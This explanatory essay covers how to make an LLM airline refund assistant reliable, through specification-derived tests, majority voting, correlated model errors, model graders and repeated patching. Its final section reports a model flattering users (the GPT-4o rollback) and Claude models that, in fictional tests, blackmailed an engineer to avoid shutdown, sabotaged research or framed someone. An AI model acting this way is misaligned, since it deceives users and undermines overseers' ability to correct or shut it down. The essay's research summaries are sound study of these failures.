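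This kind of link records that somebody once wrote a test for a requirement, but it doesn't compare the number in the test with the number in the requirement. If the airline extended a deadline for claims from 30 days to 90, its tests would still pass if the assistant refused a claim on day 45. One remedy is to store the number once and have the policy page, the code and the tests read it from there. This works for deadlines and amounts, but not for a rule whose meaning is spread over several sentences.

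Formal methods don't automatically show that a program matches its formal description. In another experiment, Eisele used a TLA+ model to find a sequence in which two customers reserve the last item in stock, and a Lean proof to check an arithmetic rule. Neither showed that his Java program behaved as described, so he kept the tests and reviewed the connection between the program and the formal description himself.

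### Turning a specification into tests for a prompt

A team can also regenerate its tests from the specification each time the specification changes. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) applies this to agents. The developer specifies the agent's tools, its policies in order of priority, and a decision tree. One model turns this document into tests, and another edits the agent's prompt until the agent passes the visible tests. The remaining 30% to 60% of the tests are hidden from the model that edits the prompt. A third model then writes faulty versions of the prompt, for example one that skips an identity check, to find out whether the visible tests catch them.

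The agent has to report its decision in a fixed field as well as write a message to the customer, so that code can compare the decision with the expected one without interpreting prose.

Rehan tried the method on four agents, including one for customer support, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. Of 12 attempts with the original specifications, 11 produced a prompt that passed all the visible tests, and those prompts passed 97% of the hidden ones. He then changed each specification, for example by adding a tool or tightening a policy. With the changed specifications, only 7 of 12 attempts succeeded, and the successful prompts passed an average of 78% of the hidden tests, though they preserved 97% of the old behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. A typical run cost two or three dollars.

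Most failed attempts were within two tests of passing. Often the model fixed one test and broke another, then reversed the change, because ambiguous wording in the specification had produced two contradictory tests. This is annoying but useful, since it points the developer to the ambiguous sentence.

An ambiguity is more dangerous when the test-writing model resolves it the same way every time. If the model interprets "completed travel" as the end of the whole trip, the visible and hidden tests will both be based on that interpretation, and a prompt could pass all of them while doing something the airline didn't intend. To prevent this, Rehan has the developer add examples that settle vague terms. He concedes that a requirement such as "be empathetic" is hard to specify precisely.

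### A short specification for the refund assistant

The table sorts nine clauses by how the airline could check them. A grader here is a person or model that marks a sample of the assistant's conversations.

| | Clause | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund a ticket only if the claim arrived before the scheduled departure of that ticket's first flight. | Code |
| 2 | Pay the difference between each eligible ticket's price and its bereavement fare, counting a negative difference as zero. | Code |
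| 3 | Pay each claim at most once. | Code |
| 4 | Pay nothing until an employee has recorded that the proof of death is acceptable. | Code |
| 5 | Misstate the policy in fewer than 1 reply in 1,000. | Grader |
| 6 | When refusing a claim, give the real reason and explain how to ask for a review. | Grader |
| 7 | Pass the claim to an employee whenever the policy does not settle it. | Grader |
| 8 | Express condolences briefly and sincerely. | Judgement |
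| 9 | If a customer asks whether to fly now or wait, explain the fares without pressing either choice. | Judgement |

Clause 1 settles the question that Moffatt's dates raised. Moffatt, who applied between two separately ticketed flights, would get a refund on the second ticket but not the first. The airline might prefer a different rule, but its employees and software would at least apply the same one. The words "scheduled departure" matter too, because the booking system always has the schedule but may record actual flights late.

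The first four clauses depend only on dates, amounts and records, so a gate can enforce them whatever the model writes. They have what Stoica and colleagues call a solution specification. Clause 4 requires someone to judge whether a document is acceptable, but the specification assigns that judgement to an employee, and code checks only that the employee has made it. Many vague requirements can be split this way.

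Clause 5 looks just as exact as the first four, but verifying it is much harder. Suppose that exactly 10 of 10,000 replies misstate the policy, and that a model acting as grader flags 90% of the bad replies and, by mistake, 1% of the good ones. It flags about 9 bad replies and 100 good ones, so the raw count suggests a failure rate eleven times the real one. If $c$ is the share of bad replies that the grader flags and $e$ the share of good ones, the airline can correct the estimate:

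$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - e}{c - e} = \frac{0.0109 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} \approx 0.001.$$

But the corrected estimate is only as accurate as the airline's value for $e$. If the airline believes that the grader wrongly flags 0.9% of good replies instead of 1%, the estimate doubles to about 2 in 1,000 and the assistant appears to fail the clause. Having a person read all 109 flagged replies is safer and takes under four hours at two minutes each. The airline still needs to estimate how many bad replies the grader missed, for instance by planting known bad replies.

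The grader's verdicts can also change when its model does. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Qwen 3 got 22.6% of the judgements that Qwen 2.5 had made correctly wrong. GPT-5 mini did the same with 28.0% of GPT-4o mini's correct judgements under one grading prompt and 11.5% under another. If an airline upgrades its grader and its assistant in the same week, it won't know which upgrade changed the score.

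The airline can give the grader less to check by having the assistant insert the policy's conditions word for word from the approved text. Code can then check that passage, and the grader only has to look for surrounding sentences that contradict it. Rehan's decision field helps in the same way, though the assistant could put "refused" in the field and still promise payment in its message.

Clause 7 needs labelled examples before anyone can grade it, because two people may disagree about whether the policy settles a claim. Each disagreement could become a new clause. If customers keep asking about tickets bought with loyalty points, the airline can set a rule for them, so that code can check those claims and they no longer fall under clause 7.

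Clauses 8 and 9 are hard to specify this way. The airline could limit condolences to two sentences and have code count them, but a brief reply can still sound insincere. A list of required phrases can't guarantee that the woman whose father is in hospital gets a reply somebody at the airline would stand behind. A manager therefore has to read some replies and say which ones she would send. Criteria drift is acceptable here, provided she allows for it when comparing versions.

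## Do repeated runs and independent checks cancel model errors?

A program can send the same request to a language model several times and take the most common answer. This removes nearly all of the model's mistakes if they are random. It doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time, and the extra runs still cost money.

### A million moves without an error

Repetition has succeeded most clearly on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models of 2025 that tried to write out a whole solution usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

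Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Their program calls the model once for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns one move and the new position, and the program passes both to the next call. The strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. Calls leave out all moves before the previous one, so a growing record can't make the model less accurate.

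For each move, the program keeps querying the model until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. It discards and replaces any reply that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format. The team had noticed that replies tend to run long when the model's reasoning has gone wrong. About 1 in 10 replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,000 short replies.

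To see how well the voting works, suppose the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $a$ wrong votes, it contains $a + k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{a+k}(1-p)^a$. Now swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and its probability is $p^a(1-p)^{a+k}$. Whatever $a$ is, the swapped sequence is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the original. The chance of a wrong decision is therefore that same multiple of the chance of a right one. Since the two chances add up to 1,

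$$\Pr(\text{right decision}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is the chance of getting one move right, raised to the power 1,048,575. The table shows the result for a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required, $k$ | Wrong decisions | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
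| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead by one divides the errors by 99 and takes about one more call per move. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method can handle very long tasks. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of 3, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run at an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

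Splitting the task into small steps matters as much as voting. At 99% accuracy per move, an attempt at 1,000 consecutive moves is entirely correct about 1 time in 23,000, so a program that voted on stretches of that length would hardly ever get two matching answers.

The team concedes that an ordinary program solves this puzzle in a few lines. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, and they put the plan in the prompt. Every move has one right answer, so a program can compare answers character by character. In a smaller experiment, models multiplied large numbers and also decided how to break up the task. With enough votes, they got all the five-digit products right and 95% of the six-digit ones. That is encouraging, but multiplication also has a single right answer.

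### When more votes make the error more certain

Under the formula, requiring a larger lead makes the airline's decisions more accurate only if $p$ is above one half. If the right answer has a 40% chance on some step and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of 3 votes lowers the chance of a right decision from 40% to 23%, and a lead of 10 lowers it to 1.7%. When the wrong answers differ from one another, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more common than each of the others. This doesn't help with a decision to approve or refuse a refund, which has only one wrong answer.

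If the refund assistant misreads a British customer's 05/11 as May 11 nine times in ten, it gets the date right for one such customer in ten on a single run. Repeating the run until one answer leads by 3 votes lowers that to about one in 730.

An average score hides this problem. One assistant might have a 1% chance of error on every claim, while another is always right on 99% of claims and always wrong on the rest. Both would average 99% on a test that runs each claim once. With a lead of 3, the first assistant's errors fall to about 1 in a million, while the second still gets 1 claim in 100 wrong. The airline has to run each test claim several times to tell them apart.

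Even the Hanoi run had some moves that were much harder than the rest. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The team found many more such moves when they accepted long or badly formatted replies, and fewer when they discarded them. One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. In the sample replies, the model misread the bottom disk of a pile as the top one and proposed an illegal move. Two wrong answers proposed the same move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as different answers. The right answer won the vote, but Meyerson and colleagues warn that one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

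### Five runs of the same airline task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* examines how much models vary between runs on more realistic work. Researchers at Princeton ran agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 airline tasks, in which an agent changes bookings, handles cancellations and issues refunds for a simulated customer. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but another group had found mistakes in 24 of them. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for every model that supported this.

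They divided reliability into four dimensions: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, which covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results. To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, they took the share $\hat p$ of successful runs on each task and averaged

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

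Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. An agent that failed the same tasks every time would have scored high on consistency, so the low scores mean that many failures happen on some runs but not others. A customer's refund may therefore depend on luck, but voting across runs might correct some of these failures. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, so a program comparing runs would have to compare the proposed refunds rather than every action, and do so before any refund was paid.

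Results on the other dimensions were mixed. Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers reworded the request. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Across all measures except safety, which the team scored separately, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, though it improved moderately on the airline tasks.

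An assistant that reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right on 90% of them is perfectly *calibrated*, but its confidence can't help an employee choose which claims to check for mistakes. In the predictability results, recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones. On the airline tasks, however, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by setting aside their lowest-confidence answers.

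The study used 26 airline tasks and one agent design for each set, so its results can't establish how any particular product would behave. It also used a model to judge rule violations.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions and asked each model every question six times. From the six runs they estimated how often a model would be right on one try, on at least one of four tries, and on all four. Their strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, or sixteen times in a row.

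| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all sixteen answers must be right. The second comparison matters more to an airline that handles thousands of claims a day.

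The "at least one of four" column shows the highest score voting could reach, because a vote can't choose an answer that never appears. For GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries could add at most 0.1 points. It makes few mistakes on these questions, but it repeats nearly all of them on every try. For the other 17 models, choosing the right answer whenever it appears among the four would remove between 29% and 48% of the errors. A majority vote would remove fewer, since the right answer must also be the most common one. Kelly and colleagues similarly estimate that about half of the shortfall on their strictest measure comes from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right on only some runs.

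Changing the question may work better than repeating it. Among the twelve best models, most question families with any failure had only one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six runs. A model that misreads a claim every time might therefore read it correctly if the airline's software presented the same facts differently, for instance with the dates written out. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes for this reason. Whether this would work for refunds is still a guess, because questions in a family often have different answers, and Kelly and colleagues didn't test voting across them.

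Letting the model reason for longer is another option, but how much it helps depends heavily on the kind of question. On mathematical and rule-following questions, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strictest measure from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions about pictures, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Misread images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so the airline has more reason to worry about photographed boarding passes than typed messages.

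These failure rates don't apply to everyday requests, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more dependable. Individual people, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly.

### Different models, the same wrong answer

Having several models vote may not correct one model's repeated mistakes, because the other models can make the same ones. In one family of four questions that Kelly and colleagues describe, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The 18 models got that question wrong on 78 of 108 runs, but made only 11 mistakes on the other three questions combined. Adding a second or third company's model to the vote would probably not have helped much on that question.

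Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on a much larger scale. They used the recorded answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on another. Across all pairs of models, when both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%.

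Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Two accurate models also did so more often, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Buyers therefore can't safely assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

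Some of this agreement comes from how the test questions were written and graded. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to make certain wrong options tempting, and an error in the answer key would make good models appear to share a mistake. Both effects might also help explain why the more accurate models agree more. Tempting options are still a problem for anyone who relies on a vote, since real claims also contain details that mislead most readers in the same direction.

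Voting depends both on whether models agree on an option and on how often two models fail on the same input. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied these shared failures in programs in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, as Knight and Leveson had done with students. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The team discarded any program that failed three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, and simulated majority votes.

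Voting among programs raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. A program or group counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain the researchers calculated for programs that fail independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, these figures dropped to 27% and 24%.

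Mixing models helped, while asking one model to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its highest-scoring pairing. An airline with a fixed budget should probably find its best model before paying to run several together.

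The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. Programs with different test results can still share a misunderstanding. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged.

The calculation of independent failure assumes that all tests are equally hard, so some of the overlap reflects hard tests rather than a common mistake. This makes little difference to a vote, which fails in either case. A larger limitation is that the team left out the biggest models, and the models it tested are now old. Still, the result agrees with what Ron and colleagues found with coding agents.

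One small model succeeded in the Hanoi puzzle with itself as the only voter, while groups from a single model did badly here, because the Hanoi prompt supplied the method. Most errors in the puzzle were therefore slips in applying the method, and a slip is unlikely to recur on the next try. A model that writes a program has to choose the method itself. If it chooses a bad one because of how it understands the problem, it will often choose it again.

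### When one model grades another

Shared errors also distort tests that use a model as the grader. Kim and colleagues found that when a grader's own answers served as the answer key, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose, for example, that the grader would answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. A weaker model gets 80 right, and its 20 errors include all 10 questions that the grader gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10, the grader accepts 86 answers, 80 right and 6 wrong. A stronger model gets 95 right, and its 5 errors all fall among the grader's 10. If it shares 3 of those errors with the grader, the grader accepts 93 answers, 90 right and 3 wrong. The measured gap between the models is then 7 points, although the real gap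 is 15.

A grader does much better when it has a reliable reference to compare with. Kelly and colleagues gave their grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correct answer to every question. A model from another company then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly deserving credit. The airline can do the same for refund decisions by having an employee decide each test claim in advance. For the assistant's explanations, the airline can at least give the grader the approved policy text, though an ambiguous policy can still mislead both the grader and the assistant.

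Adding more graders and checking that they agree gives less assurance than it seems to. Suppose two graders each approve 95% of replies without reading them. They will still agree on

$$0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$$

of replies by chance. Statisticians have measures that subtract this chance agreement, but Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating agents reported none. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of problem, so the share in the whole field may differ.

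Even agreement well above chance shows only that the graders respond to the same things. They may all favour confident wording, or all miss a false statement about the deadline. To detect such shared errors, the airline has to compare some of their marks with those of a person who knows the fare rules. It also has to check the test claims themselves, because if most of them should be refused, an assistant that refuses everyone will score very well even when every grader marks correctly. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one benchmark.

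### Where repetition helps a refund assistant

Repetition suits short tasks with one right answer, such as copying a booking number from a typed message or sorting messages into refund claims and other requests. A program can compare the answers exactly, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be slips. The airline should still confirm this by running each of a few hundred labelled examples five times. If most errors appear on only one or two runs of an example, voting will remove them. Examples that fail on all five runs show how many errors voting would leave behind.

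Voting across runs works badly for questions of interpretation. If the policy doesn't define "completed travel", the model may choose the same reading on every run, and a vote then makes that reading look like a settled answer. Voting may not help much with photographs either, because models often misread the same pictures. Prompt injection is also a shared cause of error, because the hidden instruction reaches every run and every model that reads the attachment.

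The program can't choose the assistant's wording directly by vote, since two good replies will rarely match word for word. The airline can have the program make the decision by vote across repeated runs and then ask for the reply, though the reply may still contradict the decision.

Disagreement between runs is often more useful than the majority answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims the assistant always gets 980 right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the last 10 right half the time. A single run makes 15 mistakes on average. A majority of three runs also makes 15, because the majority is still right only half the time on the last 10 claims. If the program passes a claim to an employee whenever the three runs disagree, the employee receives 7 or 8 claims, and about 11 mistakes remain. Ten of those are claims the assistant always gets wrong, so more runs will not find them.

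## Does repeated patching make a system reliable?

Running a model repeatedly cannot remove a mistake that it makes every time. Somebody has to find and repair the mistake, then wait for the next one to appear. Engineers have studied this routine in ordinary software for about half a century, and it usually works there, though each round of repairs improves reliability less than the one before. It is less dependable for prompts and trained models, where a repair can change behaviour unrelated to the failure.

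### The frequent faults go first

A *fault* is a flaw in a program, and a *failure* happens when an input triggers it. A *reliability growth model* uses the times between failures, recorded while developers repair each fault, to estimate the program's current and future reliability. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes several families of such models, including some that also use information about defects in earlier releases. According to Littlewood and Strigini, no single model is accurate for every program, but engineers can apply several to the same failures and learn which predictions to trust. Companies mostly patched without these statistics, and Chillarege (2024) writes that industry's acceptance of the research was muted.

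Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a command and control system under test. By its 40th failure, it had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By its 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, and the estimate was 1,054. Total testing time had increased almost 12-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure had increased less than 4-fold.

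This happens because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures, and the frequent ones show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation, the same figure Hoare used in his calculation about obscure errors. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM concluded that most of the benefit of repair came from a fairly small number of faults that caused frequent problems and were found early. Fixes also contained mistakes of their own. So for most faults found after a program had seen some hundreds of months of use, he thought a typical customer should wait for the problem to occur before installing the fix.

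How much trouble can the remaining faults cause? Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a simple limit. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate $\lambda$. The chance that it stays hidden for a time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so on average it still contributes $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$ to the program's failure rate. If $\lambda$ is high, developers have almost certainly found the fault already. If $\lambda$ is low, the fault does little harm even though it survives. The worst case lies in between, at $\lambda = 1/t$, where the contribution is $1/(et)$. For a program that began with $N$ faults,

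$$\text{expected failure rate} \le \frac{N}{e\,t}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

If the airline's payment software began with 30 faults and has handled a million claims, it should now fail on at most about 1 claim in 90,000, whichever faults remain. The same limit suggests how many faults the command and control system still had. Its total testing time was 70 times its final average time between failures, so it must have started with at least $70 \times 2.718 \approx 190$ faults. If each of the 130 repairs removed one, at least 60 were left.

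The limit held fairly well in an experiment with 31 known faults, where most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. Bishop and Bloomfield expect it to be pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. The limit's weak point is that developers have to estimate $N$ in advance, for instance from the length of the code. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because the standard's writers had no confidence in the available methods.

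The calculation also assumes that people keep using the software in the same way, that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, and that developers fix every fault the first time it causes a failure. The airline would especially struggle to meet the last condition, since few customers report a refund they weren't owed. If the airline notices only 1 wrong decision in 20, the limit rises twentyfold, from 1 claim in 90,000 to 1 in 4,500.

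### When a repair adds a fault

Most reliability growth models assume that repairs succeed, or average out the effects of bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought this unacceptable for safety-critical software, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the software. They thought confidence in a repair could come only from running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by that repair. Bishop and Bloomfield worried less, because developers will eventually find the new fault as they found the old one. The two positions are compatible because some systems can tolerate a bad repair until it is fixed and others may not. An airline can recover from a bad week of refunds and benefit from the long-term trend, but a single bad repair to an aircraft's software may cause a crash.

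The long-term trend still depends on how many faults the repairs add. Suppose each repair introduces $q$ new faults on average. Repairing the original $N$ faults creates $qN$ more, repairing those creates $q^2N$, and so on. When $q$ is below 1, the expected total is

$$N + qN + q^2N + \dots = \frac{N}{1-q}.$$

With 30 original faults, the developers need about 38 repairs if $q = 0.2$ and 300 if $q = 0.9$. If $q$ is 1 or more, the expected number of repairs is infinite. Whether patching converges on a reliable system therefore depends partly on $q$, which a team can estimate by counting the regressions its repairs cause.

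### When somebody is looking for the rare fault

A fault that ordinary use triggers once in 5,000 years is harmless until an attacker works out how to trigger it at will. The security specialists Gary McGraw and Marcus Ranum criticised the industry's habit of "penetrate and patch", in which a company waits for someone to find a hole in its product and then closes it. Developers can patch only the holes they know about. A hurried patch may treat only the symptom or add a new flaw, and many customers never install it.

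Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find, and the company finds and repairs 100 of them. If an attacker independently finds one of the 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it hasn't been repaired. A faster search tool doesn't change those odds unless the company also repairs more flaws. If the company finds 900 flaws but still repairs only 100, it also has a list of 800 working attacks that it must keep secret.

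Repairing the cause can do much better, because it also closes holes nobody has found, as the standard defence against SQL injection does. Prompt injection has no equivalent defence, so adding a sentence to the prompt for each trick customers discover leaves the airline in the position McGraw and Ranum described.

### Adding a rule to a prompt

In ordinary code, a developer can limit a fix to the cases that need it. For example, adding a branch that runs only when the customer has already flown does not change how the program handles other claims. A sentence in a prompt cannot be confined this way, so a rule written for one kind of claim can influence the reply to any other.

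Reiter, a computer scientist who builds systems that generate text, describes this in *Software engineering of prompts*. His team often looks for cases where the model fails, adds rules to the prompt and tries again, but sometimes a new rule leads the model to make new errors. He has seen the same thing when debugging conventional programs, but he thinks the problem is bigger with prompts because a seemingly trivial edit can greatly change the output. He is used to feeling in control of the software he writes, but with prompts he feels more as if he is "randomly manipulating a super-complex artefact". He says most non-programmers he knows who build things this way aren't worried, because a flawed system is still much better for them than no system. That is sensible when users can see and discard a bad answer, but the refund assistant's customers can't do that.

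A rough calculation shows how patching a prompt could begin well and then stall. Suppose each new rule repairs one fault, but has a 1% chance of creating a new fault through each rule already in the prompt. The tenth rule adds 0.09 faults on average, which hardly matters. By the hundredth rule, each repair adds about as many faults as it removes. If the prompt began with $F$ faults, the number left after $n$ repairs is about

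$$F - n + \frac{n^2}{200}.$$

A hundred repairs remove a net total of only 50 faults, and any more make the assistant worse. The 1% is invented, and real rules don't interfere with each other so evenly. But if interference grows with the length of the prompt, a developer can lower $q$ by deleting rules the model no longer needs or moving them into code.

Teams often don't dare to delete anything. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls prompts *prompt debt* when they have no owner or tests and contain phrases whose purpose nobody remembers. He blames the cost of testing, since rerunning tests of ordinary code costs almost nothing, while every evaluation of a prompt requires paid model calls. This explanation is less convincing for an airline. Running 200 cases five times each, with three calls per run, takes 3,000 calls. At one cent a call, that is \$30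 per change, far less than one wrong refund of the size in Moffatt's case. Paying people to mark the replies would cost more.

An edit to a prompt also reaches every user at once. In May 2025, as Dingler recounts, one unreviewed change to the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI announced that it would publish the prompts and require review of every change. A reviewer would probably have objected to that instruction. Review gives much less protection against a reasonable sentence with an unexpected side effect, because a reviewer can't see the side effect by reading the sentence. To catch it, the team has to rerun its old cases.

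### How many ways can a product fail?

Patching would eventually succeed if a product could fail in only a limited number of ways. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues argue in *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) that this assumption is reasonable for a product with a fixed use, but not for language models in general.

The paper's negative result concerns open-ended use. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, and each is left unfixed by every finite set of repairs that handled the earlier ones, then no finite set of repairs can handle them all. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The result also counts every kind of failure equally, however rare, so the remaining kinds might together cause very few failures in practice, as the paper acknowledges.

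For the positive result, they define a deployment by what stays fixed over a period of time. Their list includes the range of requests, the data formats, the users, the reference documents, the policies, the standard for judging answers and the length of the task. Within those limits they assume that the number of kinds of failure is finite and that a few kinds account for most failures. They also assume that after $T$ failures a team will have found at most

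$$A + \sigma \ln T$$

kinds, where $A$ and $\sigma$ are constants for that deployment. With their cautious planning value of $\sigma = 1.85$, finding five more kinds takes about $e^{5/1.85} \approx 15$ times as many failures. An airline that discovered ten kinds of error in its first 100 wrong refund decisions would need about 1,500 wrong decisions to discover fifteen.

The number of repairs needed depends on what share of errors the team wants to remove. If there are $C$ kinds of error and the team repairs the most common ones first, Arbuzov and colleagues' approximation implies that removing a share $s$ of the errors takes about $C^s$ repairs. With 17 kinds, halving the errors takes 5 repairs, removing 90% takes 13, and removing 99% takes all 17. These figures apply to one difficult decision at a time. A conversation with ten such decisions, each wrong 1% of the time, contains an error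 9.6% of the time. They accept that a team that wants error-free conversations has to repair nearly every kind of error.

The evidence that failures fall into a short list of kinds comes from published collections of model errors. One collection sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In another, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures on a set of programming exercises. But one of those types was "AssertionError", which in such exercises generally means that the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Many different misunderstandings can produce a wrong answer, and no single repair removes them all. The paper distinguishes researchers' categories from underlying causes and acknowledges that nobody has measured how well they match. Nobody has published a curve showing how the number of kinds grows as failures accumulate, or tested the theory on agents.

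The refund assistant meets some of these assumptions better than others. Its task is narrow, and most of its errors probably fall into a few groups, such as misread dates and half-finished trips. However, the airline revises its fare rules every season, and a storm or strike can suddenly change its mix of customers. Dishonest customers also search for failures that the airline hasn't catalogued. The list of fixed conditions omits the model, which can change too. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the categories of failure look similar across models, but a repair that works on one model may not work on its successor, and a new model can drop behaviour that the old one showed without being prompted.

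The airline can at least measure how complete its own catalogue is. If 100 randomly drawn wrong decisions all belong to known kinds, the $3/p$ rule implies that fewer than about 3% of its current errors are of an unknown kind. It can also limit what the system handles, for example by sending all group bookings to an employee.

### Patching the model itself

Companies that train models also repair them after seeing how they behave. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its evaluations had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the release evaluations measured flattery, so OpenAI promised to add evaluations that did. These should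 catch the next flattering model, but they don't cover other traits that nobody has thought to measure.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether repairs to a model's conduct carry over to situations the repairs didn't cover. Anthropic had found that models, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

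| Extra training | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that also reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios and used about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though in the advice examples the person faces the dilemma and the AI only comments. The two methods differed more clearly on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The quality of the explanations also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote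 each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, misbehaviour in the three scenarios was 19%.

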